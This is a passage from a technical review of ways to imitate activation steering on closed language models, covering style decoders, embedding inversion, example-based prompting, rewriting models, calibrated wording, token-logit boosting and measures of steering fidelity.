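| Human-written | Kim and Jurgens's own | 27.73 | 35.53 | 54.69 |
| Human-written | LUAR | 6.33 | 9.27 | 11.77 |
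| Human-written | StyleDistance | 7.47 | 8.94 | 14.38 |

Kim and Jurgens report improvements in distance of 12.9% for model-written texts and 26.1% for human-written ones. The 26.1% is the decoder's improvement over an imitation prompt that they wrote themselves, which scored 37.54. Its improvement over the best imitation prompt is 22%. The 12.9% doesn't match their table of distances, where 26.07 is 26% lower than 35.39.

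Measuring with Kim and Jurgens's own style representation favours the decoder, because the decoder receives its target in that form. The decoder still came first, by 16% to 32%, on LUAR and StyleDistance, which were not used to build it. However, the size of its lead over weaker methods depends heavily on the measure. One imitation prompt produced answers four times as far from the model-written originals as the decoder's on Kim and Jurgens's representation, but only 1.5 times as far on LUAR.

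TinyStyler has the largest distance in every row of the table, although some weaker imitation prompts, which the table leaves out, did even worse on model-written texts. Kim and Jurgens suggest that TinyStyler did poorly because of its small generator and older style representation. A larger model might do much better, so this result is weak evidence against giving a vector directly to a rewriting model.

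These tests measure intent fidelity, because the target is a style that someone wanted. No model was steered through its activations, so the tests provide no evidence about behavioural or state fidelity. The table would be easier to interpret if it also included the distance between two answers by the same person, or two answers written from the same true prompt, to show how small a distance can get. The blogger experiment had such a reference, and its generated posts resembled the target's writing less than another blogger's posts did. The decoder's answers could be closer than the alternatives and still be easy to tell from the original writer's.

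The range of texts and models is also narrow. All the texts are short English answers to questions, so the results may not carry over to letters or fiction. Three models of similar size wrote the training answers, and Ministral wrote all the test answers except TinyStyler's rewrites. A larger closed model would probably follow a decoded prompt more reliably and imitate a pasted example better, so the decoder's advantage could grow or disappear.

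At the time of use, a user could also return to the original aim of minimising distance by sampling several decoded prompts, generating a text with each, and keeping the prompt whose text is closest to the target. This needs no access to the writing model's activations, unlike the prompt searches in a later section that try to match a steering vector's effect inside the model.

### From one text to a direction

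Kim and Jurgens decode one text at a time, so a prompt may list the quirks of a single text instead of the habits that all the texts share. An embedding direction is an averaged difference between embeddings, so many of these quirks cancel out. But as of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a method for decoding such a direction into a written prompt.

Feeding the direction straight into the existing decoder would probably fail, because the decoder was trained only on the vectors of whole texts. In the running example, those vectors would look more like the formal texts' average, (0.6, 0.2, 0.4), than like the difference $d$, (0.4, −0.1, 0). The difference is shorter and may not resemble any text's vector, so the training doesn't determine what the decoder should write for it.

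A safer approach is to decode each example's vector separately and compare the resulting lists, because the decoder then only has to handle the kind of vector it was trained on. If "uses formal vocabulary" appears in the prompts for 70 of 100 formal letters and 10 of 100 casual ones, it belongs in the final prompt. If "uses compound sentences" appears for 40 of the formal letters and 38 of the casual ones, the user can leave it out. The user is still taking a difference of means, but after decoding the vectors into words. This approach would need testing, because the decoder may describe one habit in several ways and split the count.

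The choice of comparison texts also matters here. In Kim and Jurgens's plot of their style representations, ordinary model answers lay close to answers written under the instruction "Use professional language only". If the user compares the firm's letters with a model's neutral versions, the professional tone may largely cancel out, and the resulting prompt may not mention it. This omission is harmless if the closed model writes professionally by default, but it could matter if another part of the prompt asks for a chatty tone.

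### Reconstructing a text from its embedding

The user could also turn the vector into an example instead of an instruction. They would embed an ordinary letter, add some multiple of $d$, and convert the shifted embedding back into text. The result could serve as a draft or as an example in a prompt. Researchers have studied converting embeddings back into text, called *embedding inversion*, mainly as a privacy risk, since companies often store embeddings of confidential documents.

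Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, introduced the best-known method, Vec2Text. Given an embedding $e$, it looks for the text whose own embedding points in the most similar direction:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x}\, \cos\big(E(x),\, e\big)$$

One model makes a first guess at the text from the target embedding $e$. The software embeds this guess and gives a second model $e$, the guess, the guess's embedding and the difference between the two embeddings. The second model writes a corrected guess, and the cycle repeats. For a sentence about a German glass painter, the first guess had the wrong birth date and town, but the fourth was exactly right.

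Vec2Text recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly from embeddings produced by GTR-base, an open model, using 50 rounds of correction and a search over several candidates at each round. It needs to repeatedly compare the embeddings of its guesses with the target embedding. A simpler version without the candidate search recovered 52.0% of passages when it could embed its guesses and 4.2% when it couldn't.

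Longer texts are much harder to recover. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, exact recovery fell from 60.9% at about 32 tokens to 8.0% at about 81. Seputis and Langerak (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reproduced the GTR-base result (94.0%) but found that the models work best on texts as long as those they were trained on. So a user would have to invert a letter one or two sentences at a time.

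The best evidence for current commercial embeddings comes from Elaasar and Lopes's *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026). They retrained Vec2Text for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, which took about 60 hours for each on five graphics processors. They tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters, with at most five rounds of correction. Ignoring capitalisation, it exactly recovered 24.5% of general instructions from the OpenAI embeddings and 18.5% from the Mistral embeddings. The corresponding rates were 47.4% and 31.6% for health-related instructions, 14.4% and 9.9% for Wikipedia passages, and 9.8% and 7.0% for code snippets.

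Some of these matches may depend little on the embedding. Many health questions follow patterns such as "What are the symptoms of", and Elaasar and Lopes did not include a baseline that guessed without the embedding. But more rounds and a wider search would probably raise the rates.

For steering, the important question is whether inversion preserves style. When Elaasar and Lopes had a language model reword the general instructions while keeping their meaning, exact recovery from the OpenAI embeddings fell from 24.5% to 19.8%. BLEU, which measures overlap in short word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 41.3 to 25.2, while a measure of similarity in meaning fell only from 95.1 to 91.5. This may be because the inverter replaces unusual wording with more common phrasing. Someone trying to steal information might not mind, but a user trying to capture a particular style would lose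 it.

Newer methods need less training or fewer calls to the embedding model. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) avoids training a separate inverter for each embedding model, but it recovers a text's meaning more reliably than its exact words. *Zero2Text* (2026) needs no training, and on web passages embedded with an OpenAI model, its BLEU score for word pairs was 6.4 times that of earlier methods. *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) avoids repeatedly embedding guesses.

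### Adding a direction before inversion

All these results concern embeddings of real texts, but a shifted embedding may not correspond to any text. The evidence that one can still be decoded comes mostly from *autoencoders*, which encode a text as a vector and decode the vector back into text. Lee's talk *The Hidden Life of Embeddings* (2023) comes closest to what a user would need. Lee computed directions from the average embeddings of example texts, added them to the embedding of a novel's description, and decoded the result. One direction made the description shorter and another made it more negative, while the topic stayed roughly the same. Random shifts lost details such as the book's title. The talk was a demonstration that gave no success rates and relied on an autoencoder Lee built for the purpose. *Optimus* (2020) does similar arithmetic using the difference between two individual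 sentences.

In *Educating Text Autoencoders*, Shen, Mueller and colleagues (2019) tested such a shift by adding a sentiment vector to a sentence's vector and decoding the sum. As they increased the size of the step, the share of sentences with the intended sentiment rose from 36% to 92%, but BLEU overlap with the original sentence fell from 41 to 7. Changing the sentiment requires changing some words, but at a BLEU score of 7, probably little of the original sentence was left.

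They also showed that accurate reconstruction doesn't make directions meaningful. They trained an autoencoder on strings of zeros and ones that formed five clusters. It reconstructed every string perfectly, yet its vectors mixed the clusters together, so a small shift could lead to an unrelated string. Training it to repair damaged inputs kept the vectors of similar strings close together. The problem should be milder for commercial embeddings, because their training already places similar texts near each other, but good inversion scores alone can't rule it out.

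Vec2Text is also sensitive to small changes to its input. When Morris and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each number in the embedding, BLEU fell to 13% of its original value, although the embeddings still worked almost as well for search. Seputis and Langerak found that rounding the numbers to 8 bits cut BLEU on one dataset from 59.1 to 19.0. These results show that Vec2Text relies on fine details of the embedding, which adding $d$ would disturb. Unlike random noise, though, a style direction might lead towards real texts in the wanted style.

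The documentation for the *vec2text* software library gives an example that mixes the embeddings of a sentence about a PhD student and the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, then turns the result back into text. When the second text has a weight of 0.1 or 0.2, the output is the first sentence unchanged. At 0.4, it is most of the first sentence with pieces of the second text attached. Inverting the plain average with a single guess gives "Morris was in the age of physics, the age of astronomy" and more phrases like it. Mixing two such different texts is a severe test, but adding a style direction could cause the same problem. Small steps could change nothing, and larger ones could insert fragments of the example texts. If the formal examples are all about law, those fragments may well be legal terms.

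A less exact inverter might handle altered embeddings better. The zero-shot method of Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov still works with noise of 0.01, which severely degrades Vec2Text's output. But it recovers mainly the meaning, which can be the same in a formal letter and a casual one, so it may miss a change in style. Elaasar and Lopes did not test altered embeddings, so it is unknown whether any inverter for a current commercial model can follow a style direction and keep the rest of the letter intact.

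## How do instructions, examples, rewriting and token probabilities steer a closed model?

A user can steer a model with a folder of old letters by pasting them into the prompt, asking a model to describe them, or having a model revise drafts until the drafts sound like the letters. These alternatives to embeddings need only text. Services that expose token probabilities also allow a method that acts on each token as the model writes.

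### Instructions and examples

The easiest way to steer a model is with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Make this letter more formal." The user has to be able to name the style, and the instruction often changes more than the user wanted. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) compared the changes prompts requested in qualities such as formality and reading difficulty with the changes models made. Within model families, models made some progress in changing these qualities by the requested amount, but every model had severe side effects. A letter made more formal might also become harder to read. More detailed instructions and warnings about what to avoid helped only slightly.

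Examples help when the user can't describe the style they want. The user pastes in several writing tasks, each followed by a text written for it, and then adds the new task. Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning*, with ten students who had written emails and essays and ten journalists who had written news articles. The researchers had seven texts by each writer available as examples. To score imitations, they showed GPT-4o five texts by the writer and two candidates, one by a model and one by the writer, and asked which candidate was closer in style. A perfect imitation would win about half the time.

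The table shows how often the model's text beat the author's own, in per cent.

| Prompt | GPT-4o, students | GPT-4o, journalists | Claude 3 Sonnet, students | Claude 3 Sonnet, journalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 2.5 | 6.0 | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| Optimised instruction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Examples | 21.0 | 25.5 | 43.5 | 53.5 |
| Examples and a style guide | 12.0 | 21.5 | 44.0 | 51.0 |

Examples made a large difference for both models. The optimised instructions came from OPRO, in which a model repeatedly rewrites an instruction based on earlier versions and their scores. Here the score was the similarity between the output and the author's texts, measured with the style embeddings of Wegmann and colleagues. This method is close to the search suggested in the previous section, and it did worse than giving no style instruction.

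One reason may be that the instructions were too general. "Respond with rhetorical devices, simple sentence structures, and easy vocabulary" could describe thousands of writers. The embeddings were also a weak guide to authorship. When Cho and colleagues used them to decide which of two human texts an author had written, they were right 78.5% of the time for the students and 63.6% for the journalists. GPT-4o was right 89.5% and 80.4% of the time.

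Adding examples to the prompt makes every request longer, and the model can still keep some of its own habits. Even with examples, GPT-4o kept using formal connecting words such as "additionally" and "therefore" where the students would have written more casually.

### Putting a contrast into words

A user can also ask a model to describe the examples and then use the description as the prompt. In *HyPerAlign*, Gârbacea and Tan (2025) asked a model direct questions such as "How would you describe the personality of the user given the following examples?" They also used HypoGenic, a system that has a model propose hypotheses about the author, scores them on the training texts and refines the list. The writing model then receives up to ten hypotheses, such as "The user often uses exclamation marks."

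Emails and essays that GPT-4 wrote from these lists beat those of DITTO, which fine-tunes a separate model for each author, in 97% of comparisons. But DITTO used the much smaller Mistral 7B. When Mistral 7B also wrote the texts for HyPerAlign, the win rate was 67%. Gârbacea and Tan gave the judge the same list of hypotheses as the writer, so a text could win by following the list even if the list was wrong about the author.

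Another problem is that the model can copy quotations from a description. In their example of an informal email, one hypothesis cited the user's joke "Be there or be a melted ice cream cone!" as evidence of a humorous tone. The joke came from an email about ice cream, but the model repeated it word for word in an invitation to Thanksgiving dinner. Removing quotations from a description before using it should make such copying less likely.

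Descriptions of plain, factual writing can be uninformative. Gemma 7B described one business journalist's text as having no distinctive style. HypoGenic listed features including a neutral tone, technical terms and frequent use of statistics, which may all be accurate but would fit most business journalists.

To find out what sets one group of texts apart, the user has to show the model a second group. Suppose the user has 20 of the firm's letters and a neutral version of each, written by a model from the same facts. The user can put both sets in the prompt and ask, "What do the letters in set A do that those in set B don't? Ignore the subject matter." The model's list of differences is a written counterpart of the difference of means, and a topic found only in set A can end up in it, as it can with the vector. But the user can recognise and delete an item in the list more easily than a number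 in a vector.

The user can then test the list by giving it to a model with letters the model hasn't seen and asking which set each letter belongs to. The user can remove items that don't help the model sort the letters.

Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, provide some evidence on written contrasts. They simulated users who each preferred a certain style of answer, such as persuasive or not persuasive, and assigned these preferences at random so that a model couldn't guess them from stereotypes. For each user in a training group, they generated answers in opposing styles and had a model summarise how the user's favourite answers differed from their least favourite. To answer a new user, they found three similar users and put those users' summaries in the prompt.

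With Qwen-3.5-27B, answers based on the summaries won 1.16 times as often as they lost against ordinary answers. Pasting in the best and worst answers instead gave a ratio of 1.17. With four of the new user's conversations instead of two, the ratio for summaries rose to 1.23, while the ratio for pasted answers hardly changed. Neither approach helped on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

A single short instruction did better. Spohn and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the user's strongest preference from a list of ten styles and their opposites, then turned the prediction into an instruction such as "be persuasive". The ratio was 1.79 with the predicted preference and 2.88 with the true one, so most of the difficulty was in identifying the preference. The classifier had the advantage of knowing the possible styles, and the summaries described other people's preferences. A summary of the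 firm's own letters might be more useful.

### Drafting, comparing and trying again

Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning, or TICL, is the method that Cho and colleagues developed to improve on plain examples. It compares the author's texts with the model's own failed imitations, as follows:

1. Choose one of the author's seven texts and hide it. Give the model the task that the text answered, with the other texts as examples, and have it write a draft.
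2. Show the model the draft and the author's real text. Ask whether their styles match and, if not, what should change. The prompt names eight aspects to check, including length, punctuation and word choice, and tells the model to ignore content.
3. If the styles don't match, store the draft and the explanation beside the real text, labelled as an example of what to avoid.
4. Move on to the next text, using the enlarged set of examples, and go through all seven texts four times.
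5. Test the prompt at intervals on texts kept aside for this purpose, and keep the version that does best.

For a new task, the model receives the final prompt and writes one answer. Building the prompt takes up to 28 drafts and 28 comparisons, plus the tests. The prompt is long, so each later request costs more than a request with plain examples, although providers often charge less for repeated text.

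One student had written an informal answer, full of rhetorical questions, about whether a school invaded a pupil's privacy by acting on a public MySpace post. GPT-4o wrote "I hold the firm belief that they were not" when given examples alone, but with TICL it wrote "It's simple" and used the rhetorical question "don't you think?"

For GPT-4o, TICL raised the win rate against the students' own texts from 21.0% to 31.0%, and against the journalists' from 25.5% to 28.0%. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the rate rose from 43.5% to 54.5% against the students' texts and from 53.5% to 57.0% against the journalists'. Cho and colleagues suspected that some of the journalists' articles were in Claude's training data, which may have inflated its results for journalists.

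Most of the gain over plain examples came from the explanations. When Cho and colleagues kept the failed drafts but removed the explanations, the win rate against the students fell to 23.5% for GPT-4o and 46.0% for Claude, only 2.5 points above plain examples in each case. The style guide in the table above, which a model wrote from the author's texts alone, brought no consistent gain. This suggests that describing what is wrong with a draft is more useful than describing the author, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

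These win rates are evidence of intent fidelity, but they probably overstate the method's benefit. Cho and colleagues selected the 20 authors whose texts the judge could identify most reliably, so people with a less distinctive style may benefit less. They also used a model judge to select the best version of each prompt, and no human readers rated the final texts. Both writing models date from 2024, and newer ones may imitate plain examples well enough that the method helps less.

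TICL did poorly with smaller models such as Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini, which kept imitating the drafts in the prompt that they were supposed to avoid. The prompts also didn't transfer between models. With the prompt built for Claude, GPT-4o won only 18.3% of comparisons with the students, less than with plain examples. The prompt has to be built from each model's own mistakes, so a user who switches models should expect to rebuild it.

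### Rewriting with a second model

A single model may do poorly when it has to get the content right and imitate a person at the same time. *Reflective Personalization Optimization* (RPO; Hao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) splits these tasks between two models. A closed model first answers the request without any information about the user. A second model, which the user controls, then rewrites the answer.

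The second model sees the request $q$, the generic answer $A_{\text{base}}$ and a few relevant items $P_{\text{rel}}$ from the user's history. It produces the final answer:

$$A_{\text{final}} = M_{\text{reflect}}(q, A_{\text{base}}, P_{\text{rel}})$$

Hao and colleagues choose the items by searching the history for texts similar to the request and the generic answer combined. This may favour texts on the right subject over texts in the right style, as with the headlines in an earlier section.

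The rewriter was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, trained in two stages. In the first, GPT-4.1 mini received a generic answer and an item from the user's history, and wrote out the reasoning that led from the generic answer to a personal one. The rewriter learned from these worked examples. In the second stage, it generated its own rewrites and was rewarded for how well each one matched the user's real answer, with a penalty for drifting too far from what it had learned in the first stage. The number of history items increased from two to six during this stage, so the rewriter gradually learned to handle longer and less relevant histories.

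Hao and colleagues tested the system on four tasks. The two writing tasks were titling scholarly papers and paraphrasing tweets. The scores below measure single-word overlap between the system's output and what the user wrote, with a maximum of 1.

| System | Paper titles | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model with history in the prompt | 0.382 | 0.487 |
| Untrained rewriter with examples | 0.393 | 0.490 |
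| Rewriter with the second stage only | 0.415 | 0.496 |
| Rewriter with the first stage only | 0.438 | 0.503 |
| Rewriter with both stages | 0.488 | 0.526 |

An untrained rewriter was barely better than putting the history in the prompt, so nearly all the improvement came from training rather than from dividing the work. In a separate comparison, which gave somewhat different scores for the full system, RPO scored 0.498 on titles for people not in the training data, while the best competing method scored 0.473.

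Title scores barely changed when the closed model was swapped, ranging from 0.472 to 0.477 across DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4o mini. A user could therefore change providers without retraining the rewriter. But the similar scores also show that the result depends heavily on the rewriter. It has 7 billion parameters and produces the final text, which may be less well written than the closed model's answer it replaces.

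Word overlap doesn't measure style directly, since a title can score higher for using the right technical term. Nor does word overlap show whether the rewriter has changed a fact, which would matter more in a business letter than in a title. The other two tasks, choosing tags for films and predicting product ratings, involve a person's judgements, not their writing style. RPO reduced the error on ratings to 0.252, from 0.318 with the best competing method, but this doesn't show whether it could make a letter sound like its author.

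### Can wording replace a steering strength?

Activation steering lets the user adjust the strength of a trait by changing a number. The nearest equivalents in a prompt are phrases such as "slightly formal" and "extremely formal", or a request for "formality 7 out of 10". For these to work like a dial, each step up in the wording should increase the measured trait by roughly the same amount.

*Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (2025) put numerical values for personality traits in the prompt and gave the models personality questionnaires. The correlation between the requested values and the questionnaire scores was usually above 0.85. For openness on Llama 3 8B, it was 0.486 with a brief description of the trait and 0.823 with a more specific one, so telling the model what the trait involves seems to help. *SAC* (2025) similarly attaches hand-picked adjectives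 to each of five levels.

However, a high correlation doesn't show that the steps are even. If a user requests levels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and gets 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5, the correlation is 0.87 even though the output has only two levels. A model's questionnaire answers may also differ from how it writes.

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs*, tested written replies at ten levels of anger, happiness, formality, understandability and conciseness. For conciseness they counted words. For the other traits, GPT-4 compared pairs of texts, and they converted its choices into ratings with the Elo system used in chess. If $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the ends of the range, level $c$ out of $n$ levels, counted from zero, should have the average rating

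$$r_c^* = R_{\min} + \frac{c}{n-1}\,(R_{\max} - R_{\min})$$

The calibration error is the distance between the actual and expected averages. It is zero only if the trait rises in order and in even steps.

They tried 20 descriptions of each trait on a set of practice questions and kept the ten that came closest to even steps for a particular model. The table compares GPT-4's error with these descriptions, with descriptions selected on other models, and with a standard series of adverbs running from "extremely not" to "extremely".

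| Trait | Selected for GPT-4 | Selected on other models | Standard adverbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.51 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Happiness | 0.45 | 1.25 | 1.76 |
| Formality | 0.73 | 1.29 | 1.75 |
| Understandability | 0.69 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| Conciseness | 0.79 | 1.63 | 7.17 |

Wording can therefore produce graded results, but the ordinary meaning of the words predicts the grades poorly. Reaching level 3 for formality took the description "Highly Inappropriate" with GPT-4 but a neutral description with Llama 2 70B. Zhou and colleagues found that even the order of the descriptions could differ between models.

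Individual replies also vary. GPT-4's formality ratings at a given level had a standard deviation of 1.07, larger than its average error of 0.73 on the same scale. A user may get the intended formality on average and still find that one "level 6" letter is less formal than a "level 5" letter. Newer models may follow gradations better, but in the 2025 steerability study, adding an explicit 1-to-10 scale to the prompt brought only minor improvements.

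A numerical steering strength needs calibration too. In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly a trait appeared at different settings of an activation-based controller, and used the resulting curve to choose a setting for each requested score. For sycophancy on Qwen3-8B, requested scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 produced average scores of 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5. When they trained the controller further, the setting for a score of 60 fell from 1.49 to 0.87, so the old curve no longer applied.

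A closed-model user can adapt this procedure. The user writes perhaps 20 descriptions of formality, generates several letters with each, scores the letters, and chooses the descriptions whose average scores are evenly spaced. With five letters per description, this takes 100 requests. The user should repeat the procedure when the provider changes the model. The main difference is that Jin and colleagues could choose a setting between any two they had measured, while a user may not find a phrase that falls halfway between two others.

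### Adding to the scores of candidate tokens

If a service lets users change token scores before sampling, they regain a numerical way to steer the model. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWAI, which adds a fixed number to the scores of tokens typical of the wanted style. It doesn't require training or access to activations.

SWAI starts with two sets of texts, such as formal and casual letters, and counts how often each token appears in them. If token $v$ appears $c_{+}$ times among $N_{+}$ formal tokens and $c_{-}$ times among $N_{-}$ casual ones, its score is approximately

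$$s(v) = \log\frac{c_{+}}{N_{+} - c_{+}} - \log\frac{c_{-}}{N_{-} - c_{-}}$$

If "sincerely" appears 20 times in 10,000 formal tokens and twice in 10,000 casual ones, $s(v)$ is about 2.3. SWAI then divides this by its estimated uncertainty, about 0.74, to get 3.1. Dividing by the uncertainty keeps rare tokens from getting high scores by chance. The full method also adds small amounts to the counts so that zero counts don't cause problems.

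The score also contrasts sets of examples, and topic can leak into it in the same way. In An and colleagues' politeness table, the tokens most typical of polite requests include "map" and "maps" as well as "Thanks" and "please".

While the model writes, SWAI takes the 100 most probable next tokens at each step and selects the 50 with the highest style scores. It adds a constant $\delta$ to the model's own scores for those 50, called *logits*, before they become probabilities:

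$$z'(v) = \begin{cases} z(v) + \delta & \text{if } v \text{ is a selected token} \\ z(v) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad P'(v) = \frac{e^{z'(v)}}{\sum_u e^{z'(u)}}$$

Suppose the closing line of a letter can start with only two tokens, "Cheers" with a logit of 2 and "Yours" with a logit of 1. Their probabilities are 73% and 27%. If "Yours" is on the list of selected tokens and $\delta$ = 1.5, its logit rises to 2.5, and the probabilities become 38% for "Cheers" and 62% for "Yours". The odds in favour of "Yours" rise by a factor of $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5. The same boost applies throughout the letter, so its effects can accumulate.

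An and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite news articles at an elementary, intermediate or advanced reading level. GPT-4o identified the intended level 84.5% of the time with SWAI and 37.1% with a written instruction, where guessing would give about 33%. For three levels of politeness, it was correct 77.2% of the time with SWAI and 56.7% with an instruction. Three human readers also judged the reading levels, with an accuracy of 78% for elementary, 63% for intermediate and 73% for advanced.

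The comparison with prompting is of limited use because it tested base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. A current closed model would probably follow the written instruction much better.

In a separate test, An and colleagues confirmed that the choice of tokens matters. Shuffling the style scores among the tokens lowered accuracy on reading level by 28 to 46 points. Using the scores for advanced texts when the target was elementary lowered accuracy on elementary texts from 91.7% to 9.5%.

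Like a steering vector, $\delta$ can be too large. Accuracy on reading level was 64.7% at $\delta$ = 1, peaked at 1.5, and fell again at 2 and 2.5. An and colleagues attribute the decline to less plausible tokens, which make the text less coherent. Even at 1.5, one elementary text about the Amazon contained the sentence "There are other rainforests in other parts of Africa." A small base model might have made that mistake without steering, but SWAI cannot prevent it because it scores tokens without regard to the sentence's meaning.

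At every step, SWAI must read the logits of the leading candidate tokens and change them before the model samples, so neither text-only access nor read-only access to token probabilities is enough. It also needs the model's tokenizer to count tokens in the example sets. An and colleagues had this access because they ran the models themselves.

A user who can only read probabilities could imitate the method by generating one token at a time. The user would request the most likely next tokens, add $\delta$ to the log-probabilities of the formal ones, sample a token from the adjusted distribution, append it to the text and send the text back. Log-probabilities work because they differ from logits by the same constant for every token, which cancels out. A 300-token letter would take 300 requests. The service would also have to let the user supply the beginning of the model's reply, and the user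 could choose only from the tokens it returns, which may be far fewer than 100.

Some services might instead accept a fixed list of tokens to favour throughout a reply. This would take only one request, but it would skip the check against the 100 most probable tokens, so a large $\delta$ could insert "sincerely" in the middle of an unrelated sentence. None of these variants works on a model that only accepts and returns text.

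## How should fidelity be measured?

Suppose someone working with an open model has written an instruction that seems to have the same effect as a formality steering vector when the model writes letters. To check, they could compare the model's activations under the instruction and under the vector, the text of the letters, or readers' ratings of how formal the letters are. A close match on one of these measures doesn't establish a match on the others.

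| Measure | Sense of fidelity | What a good result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between activations | State | The proxy changes the activations much as the steering vector does, on the layers and texts measured | Whether the remaining difference affects the text |
| Agreement between outputs on the same inputs | Behavioural | The proxy and the steered model respond alike to particular requests | Whether the internal causes are the same, and whether the user wanted this result |
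| Trait scores | Intent, or behavioural if the steered model sets the target | The texts show the trait about as strongly as the target does | Everything about the texts except that trait |
| Style distance | Intent, or behavioural if the steered model sets the target | The texts are close to the target on the features the embedding captures | Whether readers notice or care about those features |
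| Human ratings | Intent | These readers find the style right | Whether the steered model would have written anything similar |

### Comparing activations

A model's activations depend on the text it has read so far, so both runs have to process the same reply. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, take a reply that the model wrote under a steering instruction and pass it through the model again, once with the instruction and once without. The difference between the two activations at a token is the instruction's effect, $\Delta_{\text{prompt}}$. They measure the effect of a steering vector on the same reply, $\Delta_{\text{vector}}$, and compute the relative error:

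$$\frac{\lVert \Delta_{\text{prompt}} - \Delta_{\text{vector}} \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_{\text{prompt}} \rVert}$$

A value of 0 means that the two effects are identical, and no steering would give a value of 1. Heyman and Vandeputte studied how well vectors imitate prompts. To test how well a prompt imitates a vector, a researcher would instead use replies from the vector-steered model and divide by the length of the vector's effect.

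For example, if the vector shifts an activation by (3, 0) and the prompt shifts it by (2, 1), the difference is (1, −1), which has a length of 1.41. Dividing by 3, the length of the vector's shift, gives a relative error of 0.47. A prompt that shifts the activation by (6, 0) has a cosine similarity of 1, because cosine similarity depends only on direction, but its shift is twice as large as it should be. Its relative error is therefore 1, the same as for a prompt that has no effect.

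An error of 0.47 is hard to interpret without a reference level. Heyman and Vandeputte obtain one by measuring the error between differently worded instructions for the same trait. If a proxy's error is at or below that level, it is no larger than a change of wording would cause.

Fidelity should also be measured by comparing activations rather than the vectors themselves. Heyman and Vandeputte trained two methods that add a vector at every layer. Both produced activations close to those the prompt produced from the early middle layers onwards, but their vectors had little similarity to each other. A vector added at one layer also affects later layers, so different sets of vectors can produce similar activations.

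Even if the activations match perfectly at one layer, the generated text may differ, because later layers can attend to the tokens of a written instruction, which are missing from the vector-steered run. A test of state fidelity should therefore cover all the later layers too.

### Comparing outputs one input at a time

To measure behavioural fidelity, a researcher can give both systems the same requests and record how far each one shifts the trait. Averaging these shifts over all requests can be very misleading, as this made-up example shows:

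| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift from steering vector | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Shift from proxy | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The steering vector and the proxy have the same mean effect, 2 points, but the proxy works only on the inputs where the vector doesn't. Subtracting the mean leaves (2, −2, 2, −2) for the vector and (−2, 2, −2, 2) for the proxy, so their correlation is −1. The proxy is off by 4 points on every input.

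Correlation can also be misleading. A proxy with shifts of 2, 0, 2 and 0 has a perfect correlation with the steering vector but only half its effect. Also reporting the average absolute difference per input would reveal the mismatch, because the difference is 1 for this proxy and would be 0 for an exact match.

Braun's (2025) master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found real steering vectors that behave somewhat like the example. Braun built vectors for 36 behaviours on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, using seven types of prompt for each behaviour. All seven used the same multiple-choice questions, but some had the answer filled in, and some added an instruction, five worked examples or both. For each of 500 test questions, Braun measured how much a vector raised the logit of the answer showing the behaviour relative to the logit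 of the other answer.

Braun compared steering vectors built from seven types of prompt. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, depending on which two types were compared. On average, all seven types increased the intended behaviours, and none was clearly best. They also tended to succeed on the same behaviours, with correlations across datasets above 0.8 for many pairs. But correlations across individual questions were much more mixed, and vectors built from five worked examples had negative correlations with many of the others.

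Random noise is an unlikely explanation. Braun read the logits directly from the model, so sampling text added no variation, and vectors built from different large samples of the same prompt type were nearly identical, with cosine similarities above 0.99. Steering also worked in the wrong direction on 29% to 43% of the questions, depending on the prompt type, which the averages don't show.

The thesis covers one model from 2023 and no open-ended writing. Braun tested every vector on questions in the same format as one of the seven prompt types, which may have favoured that type. All the comparisons were between steering vectors, so they don't show how well a text-only proxy agrees with one. But if two vectors built from the same questions can disagree this much, a proxy with the right average effect could easily disagree with a steering vector on individual requests.

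### Why matching outputs don't reveal a shared mechanism

Even a proxy that matched the steered model on every request could work differently inside. As discussed in the first section, Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that many different vectors can produce the same behaviour, so observing the behaviour can't identify which vector produced it. This is called *non-identifiability*.

The proof makes three explicit assumptions: the model's computations are smooth enough for a straight-line approximation, steering has some effect on the output, and the prompts vary enough to bring out different levels of the trait. It covers vectors added at a single layer. The approximation error grows with the square of the steering strength, so the result may not hold for strong steering.

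The argument also needs a direction in which changing the activation doesn't change the output scores. The matrix $J$, which relates the activation to the scores, has one row for every token in the vocabulary and one column for every number in the activation. This gives it far more rows than columns, so there may be no direction with exactly zero effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that between 86% and 94% of directions have almost no effect, but they base this on how activations vary across 200 prompts, not on $J$ itself, and they acknowledge that they haven't proved the connection. $J$ also changes with the prompt, so a direction that has no effect for one prompt may have an effect for another.

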